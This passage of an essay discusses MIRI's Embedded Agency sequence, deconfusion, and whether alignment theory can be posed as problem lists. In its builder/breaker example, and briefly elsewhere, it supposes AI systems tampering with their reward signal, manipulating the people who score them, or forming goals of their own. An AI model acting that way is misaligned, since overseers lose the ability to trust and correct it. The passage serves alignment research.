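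The sequence ended on 8 November 2018 with MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), a short essay about why anyone should work on these questions. It presents them as intellectual puzzles rather than as a strategy for preventing particular disasters. Demski and Garrabrant were not predicting that an AI system would fail because it was "too Bayesian", or that anyone would write one in second-order logic. In most cases they did not want to link a puzzle directly to a way AI could go wrong.

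Concern about AI still motivated the work. "Embedded Agency" argues that people think about agency with the wrong basic concepts, which fit Alexei, who is outside his environment, but not Emmy, who is part of hers. Developers who relied on these concepts while building powerful AI would be in a bad position, and they probably wouldn't find better ones just by making systems more capable. MIRI calls the search for better concepts "deconfusion".

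In a comment on *Embedded Agents*, the opening essay, Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He illustrated the difference with a story from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had asked Hubinger how a fixed number of very simple robots could explore any maze. Hubinger guessed solutions and looked for counterexamples, while Garrabrant tended to prove everything he could about the robots until he found he had a solution. Garrabrant thought the story didn't quite capture his approach, but he couldn't think of a better one.

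Hubinger's method suits a junior without a supervisor much better, because a counterexample shows that a guess is wrong. With Garrabrant's method, the researcher has to sense which of countless provable facts are worth proving, and juniors mostly lack this research taste. Choosing is even harder because the puzzles are no longer tied directly to safety. If a puzzle corresponded to a particular failure, a junior could at least ask whether a result would prevent it. When a reader asked Garrabrant what the other major parts of the alignment problem were, he answered that he was trying to figure that out.

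### What readers made of it

The sequence was popular. One reader wrote that it was the first time they felt they understood MIRI's research, and another had adopted its terms as basic tools for thinking. Dewey, by contrast, had studied the agenda at length and still had misunderstandings. But the 2018 readers were describing how they felt, and nobody tested what they had understood.

*Announcement AI Alignment Prize Round 4 Winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev) reports that the sequence won one of two first prizes of $7,500, out of ten entries. Judges could apparently recognise a good description of a confusion. By the end of January 2019, Garriga Alonso was presenting the subject in a seminar at Cambridge's engineering department (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

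Readers who tried to work through the details had more trouble. One complained in the comments on *Embedded World-Models* that the essay was too vague, and posted long notes on the first two-thirds of it. Demski and Garrabrant had written that a Bayesian reasoner's predictions are never much worse than those of any hypothesis it considers. With logarithmic loss, the extra loss is at most log(1/p), where p is the reasoner's initial probability for the hypothesis. The reader derived this bound correctly, but could not tell what it meant for the reasoner to "copy" a hypothesis, or why its beliefs about mathematics might oscillate.

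Another reader asked whether an agent could just use a rough simulation of itself. Somebody answered in one sentence that the agent would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which is where logical uncertainty comes in. In the comments on *Embedded Agency*, a reader of the full text made the sensible suggestion that a weaker logic might solve the five-and-ten puzzle, because the second step of the argument would fail if a false statement no longer implied everything. The reader asked whether anyone had tried this. On a forum, getting an answer depends on the right person seeing the question.

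More experienced readers doubted that some of the questions had answers. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, was pessimistic about finding the "correct" way to reason about counterfactuals. People can easily imagine that they took the other banknote, but not that 2 + 2 = 3. When they imagine that drugs were legal, they disagree about whether public opinion would have changed too. He thought people might simply have different causal models of the world, but warned that he had not thought about the topic much.

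The commenter nostalgebraist argued that nobody could reasonably want a theory like AIXI for embedded agents. Such a theory gives a rule for finding the best strategies in a class that an agent could carry out, but the rule requires too much computation to belong to that class. The logical induction program, for example, combines fast traders but is far slower than any of them. Any agent people can build is one strategy in the class and does not search through the rest. A chess master may make the same moves as someone who consulted every possible chess player, but this does not mean the master is approximately consulting them.

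Another commenter replied that perfect chess requires searching the entire tree of moves, and that searching only a few moves ahead works decently in practice. According to nostalgebraist, this doesn't explain why the practical method works. Many infinite series add up to π, but when they are cut short, some get close after a few terms while others take thousands. Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. They want a theory for understanding agents, not for running them, but they also write that embedded agents face problems different in kind from those AIXI solves. If nostalgebraist is right, a junior researcher could spend years looking for Emmy's version of AIXI without learning that there isn't one.

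### Later work

Garrabrant went on to develop finite factored sets, a new mathematical way of describing a set of possibilities as combinations of independent factors. He used them to work out which events come before others. MIRI announced that he had finished the main part of that work and released his new frameworks as a pair of papers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which he wrote with Hubinger and three others in 2019, deals with a central worry of subsystem alignment, that a search for a good program may produce one with goals of its own. These are substantial results, but Garrabrant had helped write the sequence and did not need it to find problems to work on.

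The effect on other people is harder to measure. The forum's page for *Embedded World-Models* lists 26 later posts and comments, from 2018 to 2024, that link to it. Some develop its ideas about abstraction, but one announces a feature for enlarging images.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is a clearer case. It cites Demski and Garrabrant for the idea that an agent should model itself as part of its environment. In its framework, an agent that expects similar agents to behave similarly can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, and so cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Its thirteen authors, mostly at Google, are largely established researchers, including Hutter, so the paper doesn't show what a beginner could do with the sequence.

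### Turning a confusion into theorems

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examined the common claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Cole Wyeth was a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter invented AIXI. Wyeth (2025) explained online that he had looked for a solid formal proof of the claim and found none.

They first had to decide what an embedded AIXI would be. The original AIXI's hypotheses predict what the agent will observe and earn if it acts in a certain way, but never predict the actions themselves. The most direct change is to have the hypotheses predict actions, observations and rewards as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action, and e what it then observes and earns. Joint AIXI's prediction is

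P(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a)

where ξ is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to a sequence. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's action well, so the agent treats its own behaviour as evidence about the world.

Because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe, there may be no hypothesis that is right about the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about the actions, so they let an adversary choose them.

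Their negative result uses almost the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this pattern. Its confidence in the correct next reward falls below a fixed level short of certainty infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks towards zero. In contrast, the original AIXI has this environment among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the correct series never falls below a fixed positive number.

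The positive result depends on how ξ's probabilities are scaled. The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because the sequence might stop. If they are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns the echoing environment. Its confidence in the correct next observation and reward then approaches certainty in every deterministic environment that a computer can simulate, whatever the adversary does. Few people would think to mention this rescaling in an informal argument about embedded agents, even though it determines whether joint AIXI learns the echoing environment.

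The theorems leave much of the original claim open. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the positive result extends to environments with randomness. Joint AIXI might never choose the actions that mislead it, so the negative result does not show that it would behave badly if it chose its own actions. Both results are about prediction, and neither covers an agent that damages or rewrites its own hardware.

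Even so, the field had relied on the unproved claim for a decade. Wyeth and Hutter write that researchers at MIRI developed a version of AIXI with reflective oracles in 2015 because of joint AIXI's presumed failure. They consider that version excellent and perhaps underappreciated, although it still assumes unlimited computing power. They are less convinced by *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), which proposed the first formal measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. They think the most extreme version of this approach assumes too little to be a useful theory. Demski and Garrabrant objected instead that the approach relies on a designer who looks at the world from outside.

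It is unclear how much credit the sequence deserves for the 2025 paper. Wyeth and Hutter use the same comparison with a video game but do not cite Demski and Garrabrant, and they tested a claim that was older than the sequence. The paper is also weak evidence that junior researchers can do such work alone. Wyeth described the results as easy corollaries of *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, a 2011 paper Hutter co-wrote. A student without such a colleague might have written the same definition and then spent months trying to prove something already nearly in print.

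Once the definition existed, outsiders could help more easily. Wyeth thought that advances in the underlying theory could strengthen the results considerably. He invited strong theoretical computer scientists to work on it with him and said they did not need to know agent foundations well.

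## The argument that deconfusion cannot be posed as problems

Wyeth could invite outsiders to help because he and Hutter had already decided what an embedded AIXI was. If most of the work in agent foundations consists of decisions like that one, a list of precise problems may come too late to help with it. Soares made the best-known case for this earlier kind of work in his November 2018 essay announcing MIRI's new research directions. The essay contains much of an argument against problem lists, though he didn't discuss them.

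### What deconfusion means

Soares defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he was a worse mathematician than they had been, but he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

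Cantor's main idea was that two collections have the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. If you add eight apples to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can pair the apples with the numbers 1 to 8, then pair the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and continue forever. The collection is therefore no larger than before. But if you remove every number above 8, eight numbers remain, and if you remove every even number, infinitely many remain. Both times you took infinitely many things from infinitely many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and you cannot subtract infinity from both sides of an equation.

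The new concepts also made new problems possible. Nobody in 1700 could have posed Cantor's question of whether any collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the points on a line. Hilbert put this question first on his list of problems in 1900.

Adam Shimi, a theoretical computer scientist who moved into alignment, gave a longer account in June 2021. He wrote that deconfusing a topic means reducing it to better-understood ideas, with an application in mind. The application can be anything, including curiosity, but it determines what counts as a good answer. Shimi wanted the version of a concept that helps with the application, and did not expect to find the concept's essence.

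He also described how confused people behave. They contradict themselves from one day to the next, use a word in two senses without noticing, or argue for hours without finding out what they disagree about. This differs from not having read the textbook, because a student who has never heard of Cantor only needs someone to explain his results, whereas in 1700 nobody had found them yet.

Deconfusion is also different from formalisation. Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, repeated an earlier warning that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed in the comments, saying he valued Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect because it helped people think clearly about causes. Shimi answered that even Pearl's concepts might not be the right ones, since Garrabrant's finite factored sets call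 some of their assumptions into question. Shimi also thought that a list of good examples, or even a story about how an AI system might go wrong, was sometimes enough to reduce confusion without any mathematics.

### The argument in five steps

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument against lists, but one can put it together as follows:

1. To state a problem crisply, you need coherent concepts.
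2. The central concepts of alignment, such as optimisation or aiming a system at a goal, are not yet coherent.
3. Any crisp problem that somebody writes today is therefore either peripheral or built on a wrong definition.
4. Finding better concepts takes research taste, which people acquire mainly through contact with those who have it.
5. Lists therefore fail where newcomers most need guidance.

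Soares stated the second step outright and came close to stating the first. He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that MIRI did not yet know how to name the alignment problem. Shimi went further on the first step, writing that confusion often appears only as a nagging feeling and that stating it crisply would already be part of deconfusion. The third and fifth steps and most of the fourth are reconstruction. Soares credited MIRI's "local research traditions" and said that MIRI had needed to hire people with very similar taste, but he never claimed that nobody could learn taste from text.

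If the argument is right, better drafting would not have fixed the 2014 agenda, because ten of its fourteen technical problems were definition problems, and its writers could not have made these precise without first solving a large part of them.

Soares supported the second step with a question about chess and Go programs. Nobody worries that Deep Blue will take over the world, however fast its computer, because it thinks only about a chessboard. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", but Soares couldn't say what that meant. It can't require correct physics, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about a forest they believed was full of spirits. That leaves the question of why their picture of the forest counts as a small model of reality when a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that the question itself was confused, and said he was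 only gesturing at a problem he could not name.

A reader, John Maxwell, thought that MIRI had caused some of this confusion itself by using "optimisation" in two senses. Most machine-learning researchers mean finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI sometimes meant that, and sometimes meant an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. The distinction is useful, but Soares was worried about how the first kind of optimisation produces the second. Evolution selected genes for how well they spread, and it produced people who pursue ice cream and use birth control. Training an AI system could go wrong in the same way. Separating the two senses makes that worry easier to state, but researchers would still not know how to control what the resulting agent pursues.

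### How early formalisation goes wrong

Some of the best support for the third step comes from Shimi's own mistakes. In August 2021 he described two traps for people with a background in mathematics or theoretical computer science. One is to rush from a vague idea to a mathematical definition and then study the definition. Relieved to be proving things again, the researcher forgets to check whether the definition still fits the idea. Shimi had done this with goal-directedness, the quality that makes a system seem to be pursuing a goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on abstraction, pointed out this flaw in Shimi's proposed formal treatment, which was based on a system's behaviour. Shimi had also written a post arguing that he hardly needed to look at applications, and later decided he had been wrong.

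The other trap is to judge a definition by how sophisticated, elegant or general it is, as a pure mathematician would. According to Shimi, most deconfusion needs only simple tools such as graphs and probability distributions, though he allowed that Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false, might be an exception. Newcomers who see only the polished results may think they have to learn far more mathematics than they will use.

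A problem list could make the first trap worse. An author who wants strangers to recognise a solution has good reason to settle the definitions early, and readers may not know how much the author trusts those definitions.

Wentworth showed how badly this can turn out with an invented story about a telephone company. Its engineers want a signal Y, which an enemy can observe, to contain no information about a secret message X. They measure information by correlation and design a system in which X and Y have zero correlation, but the enemy still reads the messages.

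Suppose, for instance, that X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and that Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, because the cases −1 and 1 cancel out. But an enemy who sees Y = 0 knows the message exactly. Claude Shannon's measure, mutual information, detects the leak. It is the average number of bits that it takes to communicate X, minus the average number it takes if the receiver already knows Y. If Y is 0 the receiver needs nothing more, and if Y is 1 the receiver needs one more bit to tell −1 from 1:

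I(X; Y) = log₂ 3 − (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1) ≈ 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits

If the engineers had published a problem list, it might have asked for a practical code with zero correlation. An outsider could have solved that well-posed problem without protecting any messages.

The example shows that a crisp problem can rest on a wrong definition, but the third step is that every crisp problem about a central concept must rest on one today. The history of logic suggests otherwise. Hilbert and Ackermann stated the Entscheidungsproblem years before anyone had defined an effective procedure, and working on it led Turing to the missing definition.

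People also differ in which mistake they tend to make. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth wrote that some researchers formalise too early, while others stay so abstract that they never reach anything they could test, and so miss most of the benefit. Shimi likewise told readers from philosophy and the social sciences to ignore much of his warning and build more mathematical models. A crisp problem, even if slightly the wrong one, could be good practice for someone too fond of abstraction.

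### Propose, break, restate

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a way to make progress while the concepts are still unclear. Demski took it from a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, which explained its method as a dialogue between two characters. Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe, using as few assumptions as possible. Breaker looks for an implausible assumption, or for a case in which all the assumptions hold and the plan still fails. Builder then restates the plan. Demski regards the two as partners and invites readers to play both parts.

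Suppose Builder proposes to train a system by rewarding it for good behaviour. Breaker points out that the same rewards could produce either a system that wants to behave well or one that wants high rewards, and that the second might tamper with its reward signal if it got the chance. Builder replies that people could also score imagined situations, and so give tampering a low score before it happens. Breaker answers that the system might then try to manipulate the people doing the scoring.

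Neither player has to define "wanting" first. After enough rounds, however, the same unclear words keep coming up, such as Demski's examples "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". Once the players can't judge a plan without knowing what one of these words means, they have found something worth deconfusing, and the plan provides the application that Shimi asked for. The arguments become more formal as the game goes on. Demski considers a fiddly technical objection a good sign, because Breaker would have attacked the whole idea if it had looked hopeless.

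One commenter thought the method could mislead people, because Breaker's objections are often speculative and a Builder who tries to satisfy all of them may abandon a simple plan for a contorted one. The commenter gave the example of a system rewarded for approaching diamonds. Whether it comes to care about diamonds or about the training process depends on details of how such systems learn, which researchers could study by experiment. Demski replied that Builder is free to give that answer, and that people who treat every objection as fatal are playing the game badly. People probably often make this mistake, especially when they play alone and have nobody to tell them which objections are weak.

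Builder/breaker is a good answer to the third step because it lets a vague problem become crisp gradually. It does less to support publishing a list of separate problems. Alignment researchers already have familiar sub-problems, such as measuring an AI system's impact, but Demski noted that no specific plan combines them, so someone who picks one can't be very confident that the work will contribute to a solution. He thought such problems were "best stated informally" for the time being, to leave room for several formal versions, and that researchers should play builder/breaker on the whole of alignment before choosing a part. Another commenter believed that nobody had yet divided alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately.

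The method seems easy to learn about from text. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* presents it as something to do at home, with reading lists of proposals and criticisms for inspiration. After writing it, its author found that Demski had already described nearly the same exercise, and later heard that Wentworth ran a similar one. Playing well is harder. Demski mentions a Breaker who vaguely feels that a whole approach is doomed but can find only small technical faults. This player can still rule out versions of the approach one by one, which Demski calls slow but real progress. A supervisor might turn the vague feeling into an objection that rules out all the versions at once.

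### Three uses for one concept

In a comment on Shimi's traps, Wentworth recommended starting from several uses of a concept, formalising it separately for each, and then looking for one definition that covers them all. He did not expect to get a good definition from fewer than three uses, and compared the process to triangulation. He advised choosing uses that are as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same concept. A requirement that is obvious in one use may then turn out to matter in the others, where nobody had noticed it.

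The discussion of his telephone story illustrates this. Mutual information is the right measure for someone who wants to send shorter messages. A commenter pointed out that for secrecy it can count too much, because two scrambled numbers may share a lot of mutual information that no one with a realistic computer could extract. Another commenter noted that learning whether a number between 1 and 10 is odd or even gives you exactly one bit, and so does learning whether it is above or below 5½. Only the second helps if you need to know roughly how big the number is. Someone who had thought about only one of these uses would probably have believed the concept of information was complete.

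Wentworth's rule suggests a better way to write definition problems. A stranger can't recognise the correct definition of "low impact", but the problem's author could describe three quite different jobs that the definition should do and explain how to tell whether it does them. This would make the task much closer to a construction problem. Choosing the jobs would take research taste, but only the author would need it.

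Listing the requirements a definition must meet would not always produce a well-posed problem. Shimi compared the requirements on a concept to a set of equations, with the definition as their solution. If there are too few equations, many solutions fit. For example, the intuitions that make correlation look like a sensible measure of information fit several other formulas equally well. A reader, or even the author, may not know whether the listed requirements leave one possible definition or many. Researchers on logical priors had the same trouble until logical induction supplied a single criterion from which many of the desired properties followed.

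### Concepts that may have no exact definition

Some of these concepts may have no exact definition to find. In one online exchange, a commenter compared wanting to deconfuse "goal-directed optimizers" to wanting to deconfuse chairs. The phrase might be a handy label for a loose bundle of features. The commenter also compared the researchers to people who point to a spot on a blank map, announce that a dragon lives there, admit that they don't know what a dragon is, and promise to work it out by thinking hard about the different kinds of dragon. Another commenter replied that AI agents already pursue goals in the ordinary sense, mostly goals that people give them in plain language. But this second commenter agreed about the chairs, and thought that anyone who gained much from such a definition must have started out in a fairly odd state of mind.

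Altair takes the opposite view. In *Agent foundations* he wrote that he was "pretty sure" there are natural concepts of a corrigible agent and of a powerful optimiser that stays safe. His main critic wanted something more modest, a theory for identifying the ways in which humans behave like ideal agents and the ways in which they don't at all.

Wentworth also hopes for exact concepts. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he tried to explain why some researchers think that progress on alignment depends on first answering questions such as what it means for a chunk of the world to optimise. As Demski summarises him, he is looking for "true names", concepts that still hold when a powerful system optimises hard against them. Correlation was not a true name for information, because it failed as soon as an adversary tried to exploit it. Demski said the idea "sounds like magic" and found it too restrictive,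 though he did not think Wentworth was exactly wrong.

His counterexample was the quantilizer, a design for an AI system that limits how hard it optimises. A system that looks for the highest-scoring of all possible actions may find something bizarre and disastrous. A quantilizer instead starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human worker might take, and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was before. If a randomly chosen ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's choice has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

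This result assumes that ordinary actions are that safe, but it holds for any definition of catastrophe. It becomes useless if the system optimises too hard, because picking from the best millionth of actions would allow a catastrophe every time. However, the theory specifies how much optimisation is too much. The quantilizer is fairly strong evidence against the third step because it gives a precise result about a central worry without first defining the most confusing word.

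If the sceptics are right about chairs, the third step needs rewording anyway, since a crisp problem can't miss the right definition if there isn't one. Definitions would only be more or less useful for some purpose. A newcomer who took on a problem such as "define agency" might then search forever. The lack of a right definition would matter much less to someone whose problem specified a purpose.

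### Taste, hiring and secrecy

MIRI's hiring is the most direct evidence for the fourth step. Until about 2017, Soares wrote, MIRI knew how to speed up its research only by adding "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and it required an extremely close match in research taste. In its new research directions, staff built software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. Soares said that researchers could judge their progress from the work itself more than they could in agent foundations. A new employee could see whether the code passed its checks or whether there was a proof. MIRI therefore relaxed its demands on taste somewhat and began looking for excellent programmers, who did not need a doctorate or research experience.

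This suggests that feedback can replace some taste, and that agent foundations offered too little feedback. It does not show that people acquire taste mainly through personal contact, because MIRI was selecting people who already shared its taste and must have acquired it earlier.

Two of Soares's own examples count against the fourth step. Michael Faraday understood electromagnetism through intuitions that he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell, as Soares tells it, read them and turned them into three lines of mathematics. So a very good reader could acquire another man's intuitions from text, even when it was badly organised. Soares also observed that people working alone or far from colleagues have often done early-stage science. He thought isolation might help them develop new concepts, because they don't have to keep translating their ideas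 into everyone else's language.

When Bensinger (2018) shared the essay on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader supported this last point with a passage from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Between 1945 and 1948, Grothendieck worked alone on questions that his teachers considered settled, such as what "volume" really means. He believed that these years gave him lasting confidence in his own judgement, and that many of his more brilliant contemporaries never escaped the limits other people had set for them. But a supervisor would have told him that Henri Lebesgue had produced a satisfactory theory of volume more than forty years earlier. Few newcomers have Grothendieck's ability, but he is a clear example of someone who developed taste for definitions without a supervisor who had it.

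Shimi's history is mixed evidence. He did deconfusion throughout his doctorate, clarifying how an existing formalism related to the models that most researchers in his field used. Neither he nor his advisors recognised the work as deconfusion, so he evidently did not learn it by copying an expert. But he read Soares's essay several times over the years before he realised that it described his own research, and he had a mentor, Evan Hubinger, when he began working on alignment in 2020.

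MIRI had not tried very hard to put its taste into writing. Soares reported that people who tried to guess the motivation from its papers often misunderstood it deeply. He also apologised for his own academic papers, which did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about beforehand. Readers can hardly learn how someone resolved a confusion if they don't know what it was.

MIRI's policy of keeping new research private by default then gave outsiders even less to read. Soares worried that better concepts might also help people build powerful AI faster. He reported that researchers thought more freely in private, where they did not have to consider an idea's consequences before letting themselves think it. He also doubted that half-confused notes would be much use to anyone else. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including fewer chances to try out new researchers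 and less outside feedback.

Donald Hobson replied that this analysis left out trainees. He argued that many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs were not yet researchers and would prepare by reading MIRI's work, so even rough scraps were worth putting online once they were known to be safe. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on agents with limited impact, said it would be frustrating to duplicate results that MIRI already had. Hobson's trainees lost little if research taste can be learned only through contact with researchers, but if some of it can be learned from text, the policy itself helped to make the fourth step true.

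In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included his statement that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the organisation was scaling the research back and looking for new approaches. The decision affected only the directions begun in 2017, and the older agent foundations research continued.

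Unlike readers of a list, the people on this project worked near the researchers whose ideas they were developing, since MIRI required them to be in Berkeley, and they got regular feedback from their code. The project still failed, so contact with the researchers was evidently not enough, though the failure doesn't show whether it was necessary.

### "There's no list"

Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, has stated the argument's conclusion most bluntly, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). He told newcomers that the field had failed to state its problems well, to state the important ones, or to notice that it was failing. "There's no list" of problems to read about, he wrote, so they would have to work out the questions as well as the answers. He warned that he had written the advice quickly and was giving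 no evidence for it. As credentials, he cited about ten years of trying to solve the problem and some mentoring with unknown success.

Benson-Tilsen still thought written advice was worth giving. One of his most important recommendations was to play builder/breaker five or ten times as much as one otherwise would, starting with complete proposals for safe AI. He thought people who work only on components don't learn to spot when a proposal has merely moved the difficulty from one part to another. He told mentors to be similarly abstract with their most motivated students. He said a climbing coach should suggest trying a wider variety of moves, not say where to put each foot. So although he accepted that lists fail, he didn't think supervisors should hand out problems instead. The general advice he wanted mentors to give is easier to write down than a good problem.

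Soares raised a different difficulty for lists. He expected some insights to be reachable only after earlier ones had matured. In *A note about differential technological development*, he wrote that in the worst case conceptual work might need a new generation of researchers who had grown up with a half-finished version of the right theory. A list is attractive partly because a hundred people can use it at once, but if the insights have to come in a fixed order, a hundred readers may not be much faster than ten. Even so, somebody has to teach the new generation the half-finished theory, and there are too few supervisors to do it all in person.

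Although Shimi's remarks support the first and third steps well, he planned to publish a list of open problems in deconfusion so that newcomers could take them up as freelancers. He also hoped that someone would eventually write a textbook on the skill. *Deconfusion*, a page Demski wrote to introduce the topic, links to one such problem, which Turner and Kosoy posted in 2021. The problem is how to measure how far two players' interests agree in a game where each has two choices. Their interests agree completely if they always receive the same payoff, and are opposed if one player's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is somewhere in between, but it is not obvious where.

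Although this is a definition problem, an outsider could make a lot of progress on it. Anyone can try a proposed measure on a dozen small games in an afternoon and see whether it gives absurd answers. It is much harder to judge whether a good measure for such games would reveal anything about advanced AI systems, so a newcomer would still want to ask somebody experienced before spending a year on the problem.

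## Later problem lists and who solved their problems

Kosoy, who helped pose that problem about games, also wrote one of the field's most detailed lists. She described her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and restated it in 2023 with eighteen numbered research directions, many of them divided into smaller problems. The agenda's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

The 2018 version won $7,500 in an earlier round of the contest that later rewarded *Embedded Agency*. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later, if at all, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. Other researchers may well be reluctant to write problem lists for the same reason.

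### From AIXI to eighteen directions

Kosoy begins with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and asks what is missing. She names five main gaps:

1. AIXI needs unlimited computing power.
2. AIXI does as well as possible on average over its hypotheses, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do well in any particular environment.
3. AIXI cares only about what it observes. A person can want fewer people to have malaria, including people they will never hear of.
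4. AIXI prefers hypotheses that describe its own observations simply. Physicists look for simple laws, even if it would be horribly complicated to calculate from them what somebody sees.
5. AIXI is an ideal. Researchers also want to look at an existing system and work out whether it is an agent and what it wants.

People often asked Kosoy how one of the smaller problems could matter for safety. She answered that if an AI system lacks some aspect of agency that its designers don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect, it is probably misaligned, because the designers don't know how it works. This argument gives newcomers a reason to work on any of the problems but doesn't help them choose one.

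Irreversible actions are a good example of how she turns a gap into a problem. Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, which is the reward the best strategy for its environment would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. A useful regret bound guarantees that regret grows more slowly than time in every environment the agent might face, so the agent can make mistakes early on as long as it learns from them.

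Suppose there are only two possible environments. In the first, action A leads to a state that pays −1 at every step forever, and action B leads to a state that pays +1 forever. In the second, the two actions are the other way round. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is

first environment: 2pT

second environment: 2(1 − p)T

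These add up to 2T, so at least one of them is T or more, whatever p is. So no agent can have slowly growing regret in both environments. Kosoy calls such irreversible changes traps. AIXI's hypotheses include every environment that a computer can run, including many with traps, so no regret bound can cover them all.

Excluding traps is not enough to make a regret bound hold if it depends mainly on how simple the environment is. For example, a terminal might give a reward only after the agent enters the right password, a string of n + 1 zeros and ones. The password takes only about n bits to describe, but the agent needs about 2ⁿ guesses to find it, even though wrong guesses do no harm and it can always start again.

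Anybody who knows some probability theory can check these arguments. Deciding what should replace the regret bound is harder, and is a definition problem. Kosoy suggests several ways to begin. One is to look for a fast algorithm that comes within a fixed ratio of the best possible plan, given the agent's initial beliefs. Another is to consider an agent that starts with actions it knows to be safe and gradually discovers more. The first is already close to a construction problem.

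### The conjecture in Direction 17.5

Direction 17 addresses the fifth gap with a measure of how much a policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, behaves like an agent. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that describes something. For an agent whose initial beliefs are known, the measure is

g₀(π) = the largest value, over all goals U, of [smallest K(π′) − K(U)]

where π′ ranges over all policies that do at least as well as π at achieving U. A policy gets a high score if it pursues a simple goal so well that only a long program could match it. Without the second term, any policy could count as perfectly pursuing the goal "do exactly what this policy does". But that goal takes about as long to describe as the policy itself, so it earns a score of roughly zero.

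In Direction 17.5 Kosoy asks whether one can work backwards from behaviour to goals. She conjectured that if the same policy is best for two utility functions, the two must be nearly the same. Around any possible history, one should equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, just as Fahrenheit temperatures relate to Celsius. If something like this were true, an AI system could in principle learn what somebody wants by studying what they do.

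A reader raised two doubts in the comments. The first was that one can stretch a utility function unevenly without changing which outcome is best. Kosoy replied that this changes expected values. Suppose an agent can have 0.6 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 1. It prefers the 0.6, because the coin toss averages 0.5. Squaring every value reduces the certain option to 0.36 but leaves the coin toss at 0.5, so the agent now chooses the coin toss.

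The reader's other doubt was that one might be able to change the utility function only in situations the best policy never reaches. In Go, for example, giving some weird position a value of −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy called this a "good catch" and agreed that the conjecture was obviously false as stated. She gave a simpler counterexample, in which the second utility function equals the first except that it is zero everywhere after some action the policy never takes. She then suggested repairs, and the agenda now carries a note that the stated version is false but other versions might be true.

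The reader had not yet read all the definitions and was only asking for a quick opinion. Somebody who tried to prove the conjecture could have lost weeks, although a careful person would probably have found the flaw sooner. The exchange supports the idea that strangers can make progress on a written list, since one example was enough to refute the conjecture. Choosing which repaired version was worth proving was harder, and the reader left that to Kosoy.

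Kosoy learned less from other comments. One reader argued at length that the measure could give low scores to very capable agents, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be short. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and expected the measure to be only a toy model.

Other researchers had also worked on some of the problems, apparently without needing Kosoy's list or supervision. She later noted that the model she had proposed in Direction 9 already existed in the academic literature under another name, and that others had made significant progress on Direction 11 that she did not know about when she wrote the list.

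### Enough problems, too few people

In a later note on the agenda, Kosoy wrote that it still had more "shovel-ready" open problems than researchers, so the bottleneck was the number of competent researchers. If she is right, the first premise of the argument for lists is false for her agenda, because newcomers can already find problems there. Newcomers lack the ability to work on these problems, and a longer list would not help with that.

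When Benson-Tilsen said "there's no list," he meant a list of the important problems, so his remark doesn't contradict Kosoy. A newcomer who doubts her approach could read all eighteen directions and find none they think is worth a year of their life. Kosoy is also judging her own problems, and a newcomer may disagree that they are ready.

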